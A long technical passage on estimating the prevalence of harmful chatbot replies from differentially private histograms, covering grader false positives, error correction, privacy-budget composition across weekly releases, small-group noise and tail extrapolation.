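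The larger problem was a cutoff meant to keep private links out of the data. Facebook included an address only if about 100 users had shared it publicly. Allen, Mobius and colleagues, in a *Research note* (2021), compared the table with browsing that the market-research company Nielsen recorded from a representative panel of American web users. In December 2018, fake news made up 10% of clicks in Facebook's table but only 2.5% in the panel. People tend to share fake news publicly, so the cutoff removed much less of it than of other content. Facebook's table included 84% of the fake news addresses in the panel sample, compared with 50% of other news addresses and 23% of non-news addresses.

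Dropping rarely shared addresses here made fake news look four times as common, whereas dropping small bins in the invented service made harm look rarer. The cutoff had mostly deleted harmless material. A company that removes rare categories therefore can't assume it knows the direction of the error. Allen and colleagues recommend removing the cutoff and relying on noise alone or, where an address might itself be private, publishing only the name of the site.

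In September 2021, Facebook announced that it had accidentally omitted about half of its American users, those with no detectable political leaning, from data researchers had been using for over a year. In their *Addendum to* the note (2022), Allen and colleagues repeated the analysis with corrected data, and the share of fake news fell from 10% to 7%, still about three times the panel's figure. There had been a clue to the mistake in their original comparison, where applying Facebook's cutoff to the Nielsen panel gave 7%, so the cutoff could not fully explain the 10% in Facebook's table.

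## Errors in the harm score itself

In the Facebook data, the privacy noise did less damage than a cutoff and a missing group of users. In a harm histogram, the main source of error is probably the automated grader, whose scores we have so far assumed to be right. If those scores are wrong, even a very precise estimate of the 99th percentile could mostly reflect the grader's mistakes.

### How false alarms fill the tail

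Suppose that 0.1% of the week's replies are truly harmful and that a score above 0.8 counts as a flag. The grader flags 90% of the harmful replies (its sensitivity, or recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). That sounds like a good grader, but this is what it does with 19.9 million replies:

| | Replies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 19,900 | 17,910 |
| Harmless | 19,880,100 | 198,801 |
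| All | 19,900,000 | 216,711 |

The grader flags 1.09% of all replies, and only about 8% of the flagged replies are harmful. The number of flagged replies is close to the 219,800 that score above 0.8 in the invented week, so most of that tail could be false alarms.

The top 1% of scores covers 199,000 replies, of which at most 17,910 (9%) are harmful. A harm this rare calls for the 99.9th percentile, but using it helps only if the grader scores harmful replies higher than its false alarms. If harmful replies and false alarms are evenly mixed, about 8% of the top 0.1% is harmful. The histogram looks the same whether or not they are evenly mixed.

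The grader overstates the number of harmful replies by about 197,000, which is 70 times the privacy noise of 2,828 replies in the four bins above 0.8.

False alarms also hide changes. If the true rate doubled to 0.2%, the flagged share would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%.

Counting users by their worst score makes the problem worse, because each reply is another chance of a false alarm. A user who receives ten harmless replies has a 9.6% chance of at least one false alarm, and a user who receives 1,000 is almost certain to have one. The worst-score histogram would put about 10.5% of users above 0.8 even if the model had produced nothing harmful all week.

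### How real graders compare with people

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its October 2025 figures that "we have to tolerate some false positives" to get useful recall. It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A test that was right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, would flag about 100 healthy people for every sick one. OpenAI's message rates are about that low. At a rate of 0.01% and a recall of 90%, most flags are correct only if the false-positive rate is below 0.009%. OpenAI's post doesn't include the false-positive rate behind its figures.

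Studies that compare language-model graders with people mostly find that the graders overestimate harm. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 models on conversations with AI companions. The models wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless conversations; the rate was 26% for GPT-5.4 and 23% for Claude Opus 4.6. In *SARSteer* (2025), annotators labelled 500 replies without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader had wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe replies and missed only three of the 186 unsafe ones. It tended to flag safe replies because of their topic. *Blind Refusal* (2026) also found that its grader overestimated harm, but when the grader rated a reply harmless, the two reviewers' consensus was always that it was harmless.

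These tests consist largely of difficult cases. A grader that misjudges 14% of safe replies about dangerous topics will misjudge far fewer replies about ordinary topics such as recipes, so its false-positive rate in ordinary traffic could be well below 1%.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. A language model scored each message from 0 to 10 for how well it fitted a category, and for the most serious categories the researchers counted only scores of 9 or 10. People checked every flag for suicidal or violent thoughts and confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal flags (85%) and 82 of 133 violent ones (62%). If half of the messages came from users, the 12 false alarms about suicide give a false-positive rate of about 0.006%. A strict cutoff can therefore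 keep false alarms rare, but it misses more real cases, and checking only the flagged messages can't show how many. These participants were far more likely than ordinary users to express such thoughts, which raises the share of flags that are right.

Validation samples are often too small to establish a false-positive rate this low. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes grading 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe form appeared in fewer than one in 1,000. To check the grader, one person rated 50 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, on seven scales each. The grader gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. That is reasonable agreement, but 50 conversations are too few to show that the grader's false-positive rate is below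 one in 1,000. Even if all 50 had been harmless and the grader had made no mistakes, that rate could still have been as high as 6%. Showing that it was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 harmless conversations with no false positives.

### Correcting the observed rate

If the company knows how often the grader errs, it can work backwards from the flagged share. Let θ be the true share of harmful replies, r the grader's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. The grader then flags a share

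rθ + f(1 − θ)

of all replies. Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (flagged share − f) / (r − f).

In the example, this gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is the true rate. If the error rates don't come from the week's private data, the correction is post-processing and uses no privacy budget.

However, the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small mistake in f has a large effect. In each row of this table the true share is 0.1%, and the analyst assumes r = 90% and f = 1%.

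| The grader's actual error rates | Flagged share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 1.089% | 0.100% |
| False-positive rate 1.1% | 1.189% | 0.212% |
| False-positive rate 0.9% | 0.989% | −0.012% |
| Sensitivity 80% | 1.079% | 0.089% |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate doubles the estimate or makes it negative, while an error of 10 percentage points in the sensitivity changes it by only about 10%.

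Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, based on a system that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. They point out that when a harm occurs in 0.1% of cases, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. They therefore tune their grader mainly to avoid false alarms, and check mostly harmless items.

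Correcting for the grader's false positives requires many human labels. If people label 10,000 harmless replies and the grader wrongly flags 100 of them, the estimated false-positive rate is 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. The corrected rate then has a standard error of about 0.11 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. People would have to label about 490,000 harmless replies to reduce the uncertainty about false positives to the level of the privacy noise.

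### When error rates differ between groups

A false-positive rate that is right on average can still be wrong for every group. In the invented week, the grader flags 0.2% of light users' replies and 2% of heavy users'. Suppose its false-positive rate is 0.1% for light users and 1.9% for heavy users, perhaps because many heavy users write crime novels or test software for security holes. The average false-positive rate is then 1%. With a sensitivity of 90%, the true rate of harm is about 0.11% in both groups, so the tenfold difference in their flag rates comes entirely from the grader's errors.

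An analyst who applied the 1% average to each group would get −0.9% for light users and 1.1% for heavy users. The negative figure reveals an error, but the 1.1% looks plausible.

Differences this large do occur. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to check whether recommended products existed in a catalogue. The checker's error rate was 2% for films, 8% for Yelp listings and 22% for Amazon products. For films, the researchers estimated one of the error rates from only three labelled examples outside the catalogue, and the correction pushed three of four figures below zero.

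An accurate total doesn't prove that the grader is accurate either. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a model called Zephyr correctly estimated that 43.0% of a set of tweets were hateful, but only because its mistakes canceled out. It had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the rest. If only 20% of the tweets had been hateful, the same error rates would have given an estimate of 33%.

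The correction also fails if the grader flags nothing, because no formula can recover the number of real failures from zero flags. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. In 100 test conversations, its automated check reported no failures, but a person reading the transcripts confirmed 23 defects.

### Using a small labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference, another method, doesn't need separate estimates of the two error rates. People label a small random sample of replies that the grader has also scored, and the analyst uses the difference to adjust the grader's total. If a label is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, and flags work the same way, the estimate is

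λ × (flagged share of all replies) + the labelled sample's average of (label − λ × flag).

The analyst chooses λ, the weight given to the grader. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1 it is the grader's overall rate minus its average overcount. If people label 10,000 replies, they should find about ten harmful ones, while the grader flags about 109, an overcount of 0.99 percentage points. Subtracting that from the grader's overall rate of 1.09% leaves 0.10%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however biased the grader is, and that a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as the labels alone.

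For rare harm and this grader, though, adding the grader's scores to the human labels barely improves precision. The 10,000 labels alone give a standard error of 0.032 points. Setting λ, the weight on the grader's scores, to 1 raises that to 0.10 points, because the grader's false alarms add more variation than its correct flags remove. The best λ, about 0.08, lowers the standard error only from 0.032 to 0.030. The scores of nearly 20 million replies therefore improve precision about as much as 800 extra human labels would. If the grader's false-positive rate were 0.01% instead of 1%, they would improve it as much as over 40,000 extra labels.

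In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a condition for when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats using the same number of human labels without the grader. For a harm rate of 0.1% and a grader sensitivity of 90%, the false-positive rate must be below about 0.07%. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough to make the correction worthwhile. One of the seven was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

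Choosing which replies people read is more efficient. Pinterest samples risky items more often and gives each a lower weight to compensate. This raised the share of violating items in its samples six- to elevenfold without biasing the estimate. If the chat company labelled 1,000 flagged replies and 9,000 others, the standard error would fall from 0.032 to about 0.014 points. But the 9,000 unflagged replies would include only about one harmful reply on average, so the estimate of what the grader misses would depend on whether the readers happened to find one.

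### What the labels cost, and how good they are

Somebody has to read the sampled replies, which the histogram was meant to avoid.

The corrected figure also needs its own noise, because it depends on the labelled replies. If the company labels at most one reply per person and uses ε = 1, the noise on the number of harmful replies is 1.4, or 14% of the ten that a random sample would contain. If one person can contribute five labelled replies, the noise rises to 7, and the result is nearly useless. Sampling more of the flagged replies helps here too, because 1,000 of them would include about 83 harmful ones. In either case, the ε used for the labels adds to the ε used for the histogram.

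The labels can be wrong as well. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge replies to users in serious mental distress, and they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time. If each reply has a right answer, and the clinicians are equally accurate and err independently, this implies that each was right about 82–87% of the time. People would agree much more often about ordinary conversations than about these difficult ones. But the base-rate problem applies to human labels too. If readers wrongly judged even 1% of harmless replies harmful, their labelled sample would also suggest a rate of about 1.09%.

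In Zhang and colleagues' study, two people independently labelled 80 conversations with the ordering chatbot. They agreed on 72, but one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. When problems are rare, most of the agreement is on cases without one, which here made up 64 of the 72.

### What deleting the text rules out

If Pinterest's measured rate jumps, the system relabels the same items, and experts read the ones that influenced the estimate most. If grader error caused the jump, Dobi and colleagues re-estimate the grader's error rates and correct the affected days. Pinterest can do this because it records the sampled items, their labels, the reasons for each label and the grader version.

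A company that keeps only noisy histograms can't rescore old replies or read those in the top bin to see whether they are poison recipes or crime fiction. Anthropic had a similar problem with its risk scores for agents' actions, which it couldn't check by hand for privacy reasons.

The company can correct an old histogram later only if it measured the grader's error rates while the text still existed. Measuring them on new replies doesn't help much if the users or the model have changed. The company also can't use a new grader's error rates, because graders differ too much. On one set of Pinterest's test items, GPT-5.4's false-positive rate was 2.7 points lower than a human reviewer's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 3.3 points higher. In the earlier table, an error of a tenth of a point was enough to double the corrected rate.

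Deleting the text also hides scoring errors that a reader would notice at once. The ordering chatbot's grader could mark a conversation down only for misunderstanding the customer, poor tone or poor personalisation. In free-text notes on 220 conversations, the grader described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order 114 times, and in 113 of those cases it marked down the tone. A histogram of the scores would have shown these as tone problems.

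False alarms can be useful. At Pinterest, most are borderline material close to what the rules forbid, so an inflated rate still gives some indication of what users see. A tail of almost-harmful replies would be more informative than a tail of fiction, but the AI company can't tell from the histogram which it has.

### Which remedies help

The company could ask users for permission to read their conversations, as Moore and colleagues did, or use conversations that people submit as feedback, as Sharma and colleagues did. This is the only remedy in which people read real conversations, but users who share their conversations may differ from everyone else. If they differ only in their rate of harm, the Rogan–Gladen correction still works, because it needs only the grader's error rates to be the same in both groups. Lee and colleagues show in simulations that prediction-powered inference becomes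 biased in this situation.

The Rogan–Gladen correction also fails if the people who give permission write about different things from those who don't. Suppose only light users in the invented week gave permission. The company would measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%, apply it to everyone and report a harm rate of 1.12%, ten times the true figure. The company should therefore recruit heavy users separately and correct each group with its own error rates.

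Synthetic tests involve no privacy loss and can include as many harmful replies as the company likes, so they are useful for estimating sensitivity. They are much less useful for estimating false positives, which depend on everything that ordinary users ask about. OpenAI selects difficult cases for its tests and warns that their error rates don't represent average traffic. For the mental-health chatbot Ash, *Beyond Simulations* (2026) checks the risk estimates from a test set against 20,000 real conversations, but a company that has deleted its conversations can't make this comparison.

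A second grader can check the 216,711 flagged replies before the company deletes the text, in the same enclave if the company uses one. If it had the same error rates as the first grader but made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 16,119 of the harmful replies and only 1,988 of the false alarms, so 89% of the remaining flags would be right. Requiring both graders to agree would lower the share of harmful replies caught from 90% to 81%, which is a reasonable tradeoff for removing most of the false alarms.

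Two language models may well make the same mistakes. If the second grader repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only 14% of the remaining flags would be right. Sharma and colleagues used the opposite order, in which a cheap model discarded most conversations before a stronger one graded the rest. In a test on feedback conversations, the cheap model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the stronger model rated moderate or severe. They suggest that this screening may also have reduced false alarms, but they didn't measure that effect.

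Adding a second grader is the best first step for the invented week, because it uses no extra privacy budget if the company publishes only the final scores. The company should also ask for permission to read a sample of replies from each group of users, mostly flagged ones, and publish the error rates alongside the histogram. Until it has those error rates, it should describe the 1.10% as the share of replies that its grader scored above 0.8, not as a rate of harm.

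## Measuring again each week and for small groups

Even a biased harm score can show whether harm is rising, as long as its errors stay about the same from week to week. But every new release about the same people uses more of the privacy budget. The simplest figure to track is the number of people whose worst score is above 0.95, which was about 10,000 of the million users in the invented week. One person can change this count by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4.

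### How a year of releases adds up

If the company publishes this count every week at ε = 1, someone who uses the service for three weeks has a total guarantee of ε = 3, and someone who uses it every week of the year has a much weaker one of ε = 52. At ε = 52, one person's data can change the probability of a published result by a factor of up to e^52, a 23-digit number, so the yearly bound guarantees almost no privacy.

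That bound is a worst case, but people who score above 0.95 every week really are exposed. Suppose an outsider knows who else scored above 0.95 each week and wants to know whether one particular person did so every week or never. The outsider subtracts the known people from each published count and adds up the 52 remainders. The sum is 52 plus noise if the person was there every week, and noise alone if the person was never there. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only about 10 (1.4 × √52), so the outsider can easily distinguish the two cases. The outsider would learn little from a single week's count.

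To promise ε = 1 for the whole year, the company has to use ε = 1/52 each week. This raises the Laplace noise from 1.4 people to about 74.

Gaussian noise grows more slowly with the number of releases. Xiao and colleagues measure its privacy loss with ρ. For a count with sensitivity 1 and noise with standard deviation σ, ρ is 1/(2σ²) for one release and k/(2σ²) for k releases. To keep the total fixed, σ² has to grow in proportion to k, so σ grows as √k. Simple composition assumes that every week's result reveals as much as possible. That is extremely unlikely over many weeks, and the small allowance δ covers the rare cases where the total loss is unusually large.

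The table shows the noise on each count if a year's releases together satisfy ε = 1, with δ = 10⁻⁸ for the Gaussian noise.

| Releases in the year | Laplace noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 13 | 18 | 18 |
| 52 | 74 | 37 |

### A fresh budget or a lifetime limit

If the company sets a fresh budget each week, it promises that nobody can learn much about what a person did in any one week. A lifetime limit extends that promise to whether the person ever used the service, however long the company goes on publishing.

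Apple's early system shows how quickly privacy loss can add up when the budget is renewed daily. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, examined the code that collected emoji and new words from people who had opted in. Each record had an ε of 1 or 2, but the settings allowed a total of 16 a day across four features. The actual maximum on Macs was 6 because one feature was not yet active there. Unused allowance carried over. Someone who typed no emoji for 20 days, and then typed two in each of ten languages, would send ten records that day and ten the next, for a privacy loss of ε = 10 each day.

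Tang and colleagues argued that Apple should disclose the rate of privacy loss, let users adjust it, and set sensible limits for each day and for the life of the device. They also noted that Apple attached no user or device identifiers to the reports, but left open how much that reduces the practical risk.

A lifetime limit eventually runs out. If the limit is ε = 1 and each week uses 1/52, the company has to drop each person after 52 weeks of use. The tail estimate would then cover only people in their first year of use, and it could fall just because long-standing users had left the data. The company could instead use half of the remaining limit each year, but the noise would double every year.

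A yearly limit is probably the best compromise for harm scores. Someone who stays for ten years still reaches a total privacy loss of ε = 10, but the limit protects a weekly habit much better than a fresh weekly budget does, and nobody has to be removed from the data.

### Reusing earlier noise

Sometimes a company wants a running total, such as how many times since January a person's worst score for the week was above 0.95. Adding up independent weekly counts also adds up their noise. Methods for "continual release" reduce the noise in the total by building later noise partly from earlier noise.

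The original method uses the tree of histograms described earlier, but builds it over weeks instead of score bins. Its error grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of releases, according to *Improved Accuracy for Private Continual Cardinality Estimation in Fully Dynamic Streams* (2026). *Private Continual Counting of Unbounded Streams* (2025) describes a more general approach based on matrices as the standard in the field, and cites a proof that some logarithmic growth is unavoidable.

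*Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a simple scheme. Each week the program adds fresh noise to the count and subtracts a share λ of the previous week's fresh noise. For 52 weeks, the paper's formula sets λ at about 0.86, so the running total contains all of the latest week's noise but only 14% of each earlier week's. But an analyst can undo some of the protection by recombining the published weeks, so the fresh noise has to be about twice as large as it would be without the subtraction.

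The table gives the noise for this scheme and for independent Gaussian noise, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸ for the year.

| How often each person appears | Noise | One week's count | Total after 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one week only | Independent | 5.1 | 37 |
| In one week only | Reused | 13 | 14 |
| Every week | Independent | 37 | 265 |
| Every week | Reused | 316 | 337 |

When each person appears only once, reusing noise makes running totals more accurate but single weeks less accurate. In a 40-step simulation by Pillutla and colleagues, it cut the average error in the running totals from 6.02 to 2.34 but raised the error in single steps from 1.10 to 1.70. When the same people return every week, reusing noise makes both less accurate. Versions designed for returning users usually need some control over how often or in what order people appear, which a chat service doesn't have.

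Xiao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about advertising. They simulated 31 daily releases that protected everything a user had done, and compared several tree and matrix methods with their own, which uses independent noise and a separate cap for each day. Their method's error on running totals was 33% to 63% lower than the next best method's. They also calculated the best possible noise for a small number of days, and it was independent too.

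The company should therefore use independent noise for weekly monitoring of mostly the same users. Even where reusing noise helps, *A Fast Gaussian Mechanism under Continual Observation, with Applications* (2026) notes that continually released results are less accurate than a single release.

Rolling averages can also waste privacy budget, because each person's data counts in several overlapping periods, as Finkbeiner and Scheerer (2026) explain in *Differentially Private Runtime Monitoring*. If the company calculates a four-week total from the raw data every week, it must add noise of 5.7 to each total to protect one week of a person's data at ε = 1. If readers instead add up four published weekly counts, the noise is only 2.8, and the total uses no extra privacy budget. But readers can't work out from weekly counts how many *different* people were above 0.95 during the four weeks, because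 someone may appear in more than one count.

### The smallest change a weekly figure can detect

When the company compares the week before a model update with the week after, it has to use the share of users above a fixed score, because the worst 1% always contains 1% of users.

The usual standard is 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real change four times out of five, while raising a false alarm only 5% of the time if nothing had changed. The smallest change that meets this standard is

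2.8 × √(2 × (sampling variance + noise variance)).

The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the false-alarm rate, and 0.84, for the power. The 2 accounts for errors in both weeks. With a million users and 1% of them above the threshold, the sampling variance is 9,900. If sampling were the only source of error, the smallest change the company could detect would be 394 people, or about 4% of the tail.

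The table includes privacy noise and compares this count with the same count in a country with 10,000 users, and with the number of replies above 0.8 when each person contributes at most 1,000 replies.

| Count | Sampling alone | ε = 1 each week | ε = 1/52 each week | Gaussian noise, ε = 1 for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people worldwide | 3.9% | 3.9% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| 100 people in one country | 39% | 40% | 294% | 151% |
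| 219,800 replies | 1.8% | 3.1% | 132% | 66% |

A yearly limit makes changes in the worldwide count of people only slightly harder to detect. For the count of replies, the company could detect a 3% change with a fresh budget each week, but with a yearly limit and Laplace noise it would miss a doubling. In the small country, a yearly limit means the company couldn't reliably detect even the removal of all harm, because the count would have to fall by more than 100%, which is impossible.

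The 4% refers to flags, not harm. If only 8% of the flags are correct, as in the earlier example of a grader with a 1% false-positive rate, real harm would have to rise by about half to raise the flagged count by 4%. The update may also change the grader's error rate, for instance if the new model writes in a different style.

News events and school holidays can also change the count. To rule these out, the company could give the new model to a random half of its users and compare the two halves in the same week. The smallest detectable change would rise slightly, to 5.6%, but the comparison would be much fairer. Each user would be in only one half, so a single week's privacy budget would cover both counts.

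### Which splits are free

The company can publish a separate histogram for each country without using extra privacy budget if it assigns each account to only one country and fixes the list of countries in advance.

Overlapping splits have to share the privacy budget. If the company publishes separate tables by country, age band and product, each person appears in all three, so each table gets ε/3 and the noise on a count rises from 1.4 to 4.2. A person who uses both the chat app and the coding agent also appears twice within the product table, unless the company assigns everyone to one main product. Splitting by language raises the same problem, as Apple's emoji users show.

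The company could instead publish one table of every combination of country, age band and product. Each person would be in one cell, so the whole table could use ε = 1. But a reader who wanted the total for one country would have to add up all its cells. The sum would be less noisy than the same total from one of three separate tables only if it covered fewer than nine cells.

### Why small groups have the least reliable tails

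The noise is the same size in every group, so it matters most in the smallest groups. Near and Darais list this among the hazards of differential privacy and warn that it can amplify bias. In the country with 10,000 users, noise of 74 people is about three-quarters the size of the 100-person tail.

The figures for speakers of minority languages, minors and users of new products may be the least reliable for other reasons too. A grader probably makes more mistakes in languages it has seen few examples of, and the company probably has fewer human labels to correct them. The company may have to guess which users are minors, and if it misclassifies even a small share of adults, they can outnumber the actual minors in the group. A new product has no past data to help the company choose thresholds, and its early users may be unusual.

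Sensitive details may also get a smaller budget. *Private Federated Statistics in an Interactive Setting* (McMillan, Javidbakht and colleagues, 2022) proposes a system for Apple devices in which each kind of data has its own budget. In its hypothetical settings, age gets a total ε of 0.3, while phrases typed on the keyboard get 1. Separate budgets are a sensible way to protect people, but if 0.3 had to cover a year of weekly counts by age, the noise on each count would be about 245 people. Harm to minors would then be harder to detect because of the extra protection.

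### Pooling, merging and asking less

Pooling weeks helps if the company plans it in advance. Suppose it wants four-week figures for the small country, with ε = 1 for the year.

| Method | Noise on the four-week figure |
|---|---|
| Add up four weekly counts, each with its own noise | 147 |
| Add noise once to the sum of the four weekly counts | 74 |
| Count each person once, by their worst score in the four weeks | 18 |

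Over four weeks, the tail would contain 400 people if different people scored above 0.95 each week, and 100 if they were always the same. Noise of 18 is tolerable in either case. But the company would have to keep one score per person for four weeks, and it might not notice a bad update for a month. Four-week figures also can't be compared with weekly ones, because more people score above 0.95 over a longer period.

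Coarser bins help less. Replacing four bins with one halves the noise on their total, but with 52 weekly releases the noise is still 74 people. Merging ten such countries into a region would give a tail of 1,000 people, so the same noise would be only 7% of the tail. The program has to merge the countries before it adds noise, because adding up ten noisy country counts would give noise of about 230. A serious problem in one country may also not show up in a regional figure.

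Asking fewer questions saves the most privacy budget, especially if a yes-or-no answer is enough. The noisy check that Xiao and colleagues use to decide when to change a cap could also serve as an alarm. The program adds noise to a threshold once, adds fresh noise to each week's count, and reports only whether the noisy count is above the noisy threshold. The total privacy loss is the same for 52 weeks without an alarm as for one, and the budget runs out only when the alarm goes off. With ε = 1 for a year and one alarm allowed, the combined noise in the threshold and the count is about 6 people.

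The small country could therefore have a weekly alarm whose privacy noise is smaller than the sampling error. If its usual count is 100, a threshold of 140 would give a false alarm in about 3% of years. Every country could have its own alarm for the same privacy budget, though with 100 such countries the company should expect about three false alarms a year. However, an alarm doesn't give the count, and once it goes off, the company can't use it again until it has more budget.

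For a yearly limit of ε = 1, one reasonable plan would be:

| Use | Share of ε | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly alarm on the worldwide count | 0.2 | 32 people |
| Four quarterly histograms by country | 0.6 | 9 people per bin |
| Reserve for questions after an incident | 0.2 | 7 people on one count |

This plan counts people by their worst score. Counting replies instead would make all the noise up to 1,000 times larger, so the company would need a much weaker yearly privacy guarantee or far fewer releases.

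### Questions that come up after an incident

Suppose newspapers report in March that the model has been giving teenagers dangerous advice about a drug. If the company wants the share of people above 0.9 in a quarter whose histogram it has already published, it can read the answer off the histogram without using the reserve. If it wants the figure for teenagers and never made a table by age, it has to go back to the individual scores. That uses the reserve, and it works only for the current quarter because the company has erased the earlier scores. The company can't find out how many of the replies were about the drug, because it kept no text. It could start counting such replies next week, but by then it may have fixed the problem.

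Reserving part of the privacy budget is therefore of little use without data to query. Keeping the scores for longer would let analysts answer more of the questions that come up later, but it would also increase the amount of data that a thief or a court could obtain.

Late questions also risk false alarms. If 100 countries each have a true tail of 100 people, the highest count will typically be about 125 by chance. With privacy noise of 74, it will typically be above 300. An analyst who picks the worst country from the table after an incident will therefore probably find an alarming figure that is due to chance. Testing that country again the following week would show whether the figure is real, but would use more of the privacy budget.

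The system proposed by McMillan and colleagues lets analysts ask new questions within limits. A device answers only if the question belongs to an approved class and enough privacy budget remains, both for the whole analysis and for each kind of data involved. The budget doesn't increase for an urgent incident. An analyst could begin with a coarse histogram and then ask for narrower bins where the tail lies, without planning every bin in advance. A mistake by the analyst makes the answer less useful but doesn't increase the loss of privacy.

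But these limits apply to one analysis at a time, so ten analyses with an ε of 0.5 each could add up to a total privacy loss of 5 for one person. The same objection applies more strongly to systems that set a budget for each query, as Meta did in its test on Android phones with ε = 1 for each release, though one could argue that few outsiders would ever combine many unrelated statistics about the same person. A budget per query is easy to run and lets separate teams work without competing for a single allowance, but the total loss then depends on how many queries the company decides to run. Tang and colleagues found that, in a test version of Apple's next phone software, new kinds of data and looser settings had raised the permitted daily loss by at least 29.

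Separate privacy budgets suit weekly harm figures particularly badly, because the figures measure the same thing about the same people and anyone can add them up. The company should therefore publish the ε of each release and the total ε for someone who used the service all year.

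## What a histogram cannot show and which further evidence can

A company that stays within a yearly privacy budget can track the number of people with very high scores from quarter to quarter. It still won't know what the harmful replies were about, and it will almost certainly miss the single worst case.

### A single catastrophic reply

Suppose the model gives one person usable instructions for a poison, and nobody else receives anything similar that week. The grader scores the reply 1, which raises the count in one bin by one. The company would like the published figures to set off an alarm in such a week.

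Whatever rule it uses, some set of published results triggers the alarm, so the definition of differential privacy applies directly:

Pr[alarm with this person] ≤ e^ε × Pr[alarm without this person] + δ.

If ε = 1, δ = 0 and the company accepts a false alarm in 1% of weeks, the alarm catches the case at most 2.7% of the time. This limit applies to any statistical test the company could run on the histogram, however severe the reply. To catch 90% of such cases with the same rate of false alarms, the company would need an ε of at least 4.5, the natural logarithm of 90. At that ε, however, an outsider who knew everyone else's data could use the same test to learn just as reliably whether a particular person had received such a reply.

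If k people receive such replies, e^ε becomes e^(kε). At ε = 1, at least five people must therefore receive them for the chance of detection to reach 90%. Laplace noise comes close to this limit in a bin that is normally empty. An alarm threshold of 3.9 gives a false alarm in 1% of weeks, and it detects the replies 83% of the time when there are five recipients and 94% of the time when there are six.

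A histogram cannot identify individual harmful conversations. The grading program can, because it sees every reply before it adds up the counts, and it can send an alert about one conversation directly to a safety team. The alert threshold has to be very strict, because about 20,000 replies score above 0.95 in the invented week, far too many to read. If staff can read 50 conversations a week, the alert can wrongly flag no more than about 2.5 replies in a million.

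An alert identifies a person, so differential privacy doesn't cover it, and the company should tell users that. It should also write down in advance which harms qualify, who may open a flagged conversation and how long they may keep it. An outside auditor should be able to check a log of every conversation opened. Without such rules, staff could gradually come to use alerts as a reason to read any transcript. The company should not publish the exact number of alerts, or any other exact count from the same data.

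Reports from users, doctors or the police can reveal cases that the grader scored too low, and harm that happened after the conversation ended. The incident laws described earlier depend on such evidence. If the company has already deleted the text, its investigators may have to rely on the user's copy.

### Extending the curve beyond the counts

Some failures affect too few people to be counted but may follow a pattern visible in the available counts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or small observations, offers ways to extrapolate that pattern. For example, engineers use it to estimate the height of a flood expected once in 500 years when they have only 50 years of records.

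Suppose the company publishes the reply histogram with a cap of 1,000 and ε = 1, and an analyst adds up the noisy bins from the top:

| Score above | Replies |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 221,000 |
| 0.85 | 120,000 |
| 0.90 | 60,500 |
| 0.95 | 19,000 |

The analyst wants to know how many replies score above 0.99. The simplest method fits a straight line to the logarithm of the count, which assumes that the count falls by the same factor with each equal step up the scale. In the best fit, the count falls by a factor of about 2.2 for every 0.05 increase in score. This fit predicts 9,900 replies with scores above 1.00, which is impossible because the scale ends there.

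A more general model is the generalised Pareto distribution. Of the cases above a high threshold u, it puts the share that exceed u by more than y at

(1 + γy/β)^(−1/γ),

where β sets the scale and γ the shape. When γ is positive, the tail is heavy and has no upper end, as with insurance losses. When γ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential decline that the analyst has just tried. When γ is negative, the tail stops at a finite score. Harm scores stop at 1, so γ can't be positive.

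If the analyst fixes the end of the tail at 1, the number of replies above a score s is proportional to (1 − s)^a, where a = −1/γ. Plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of 1 − s gives a line with a slope of about 1.75. This line gives predictions of 1,100 replies above 0.99 and 20 above 0.999, with standard deviations from the privacy noise of about 14% and 25%. A direct noisy count of the replies above 0.99 would be much less accurate, because its noise of 1,414 is larger than the count.

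The assumed shape matters far more than the noise. If scores are spread evenly within the top bin, as the earlier calculations assumed, about 4,000 replies score above 0.99 and 400 above 0.999. The extrapolation is then too low by factors of nearly 4 and 20, and the analyst could not detect the error from the four counts. A grader that tends to give round scores could also give a few hundred replies exactly 1, which no smooth curve would predict.

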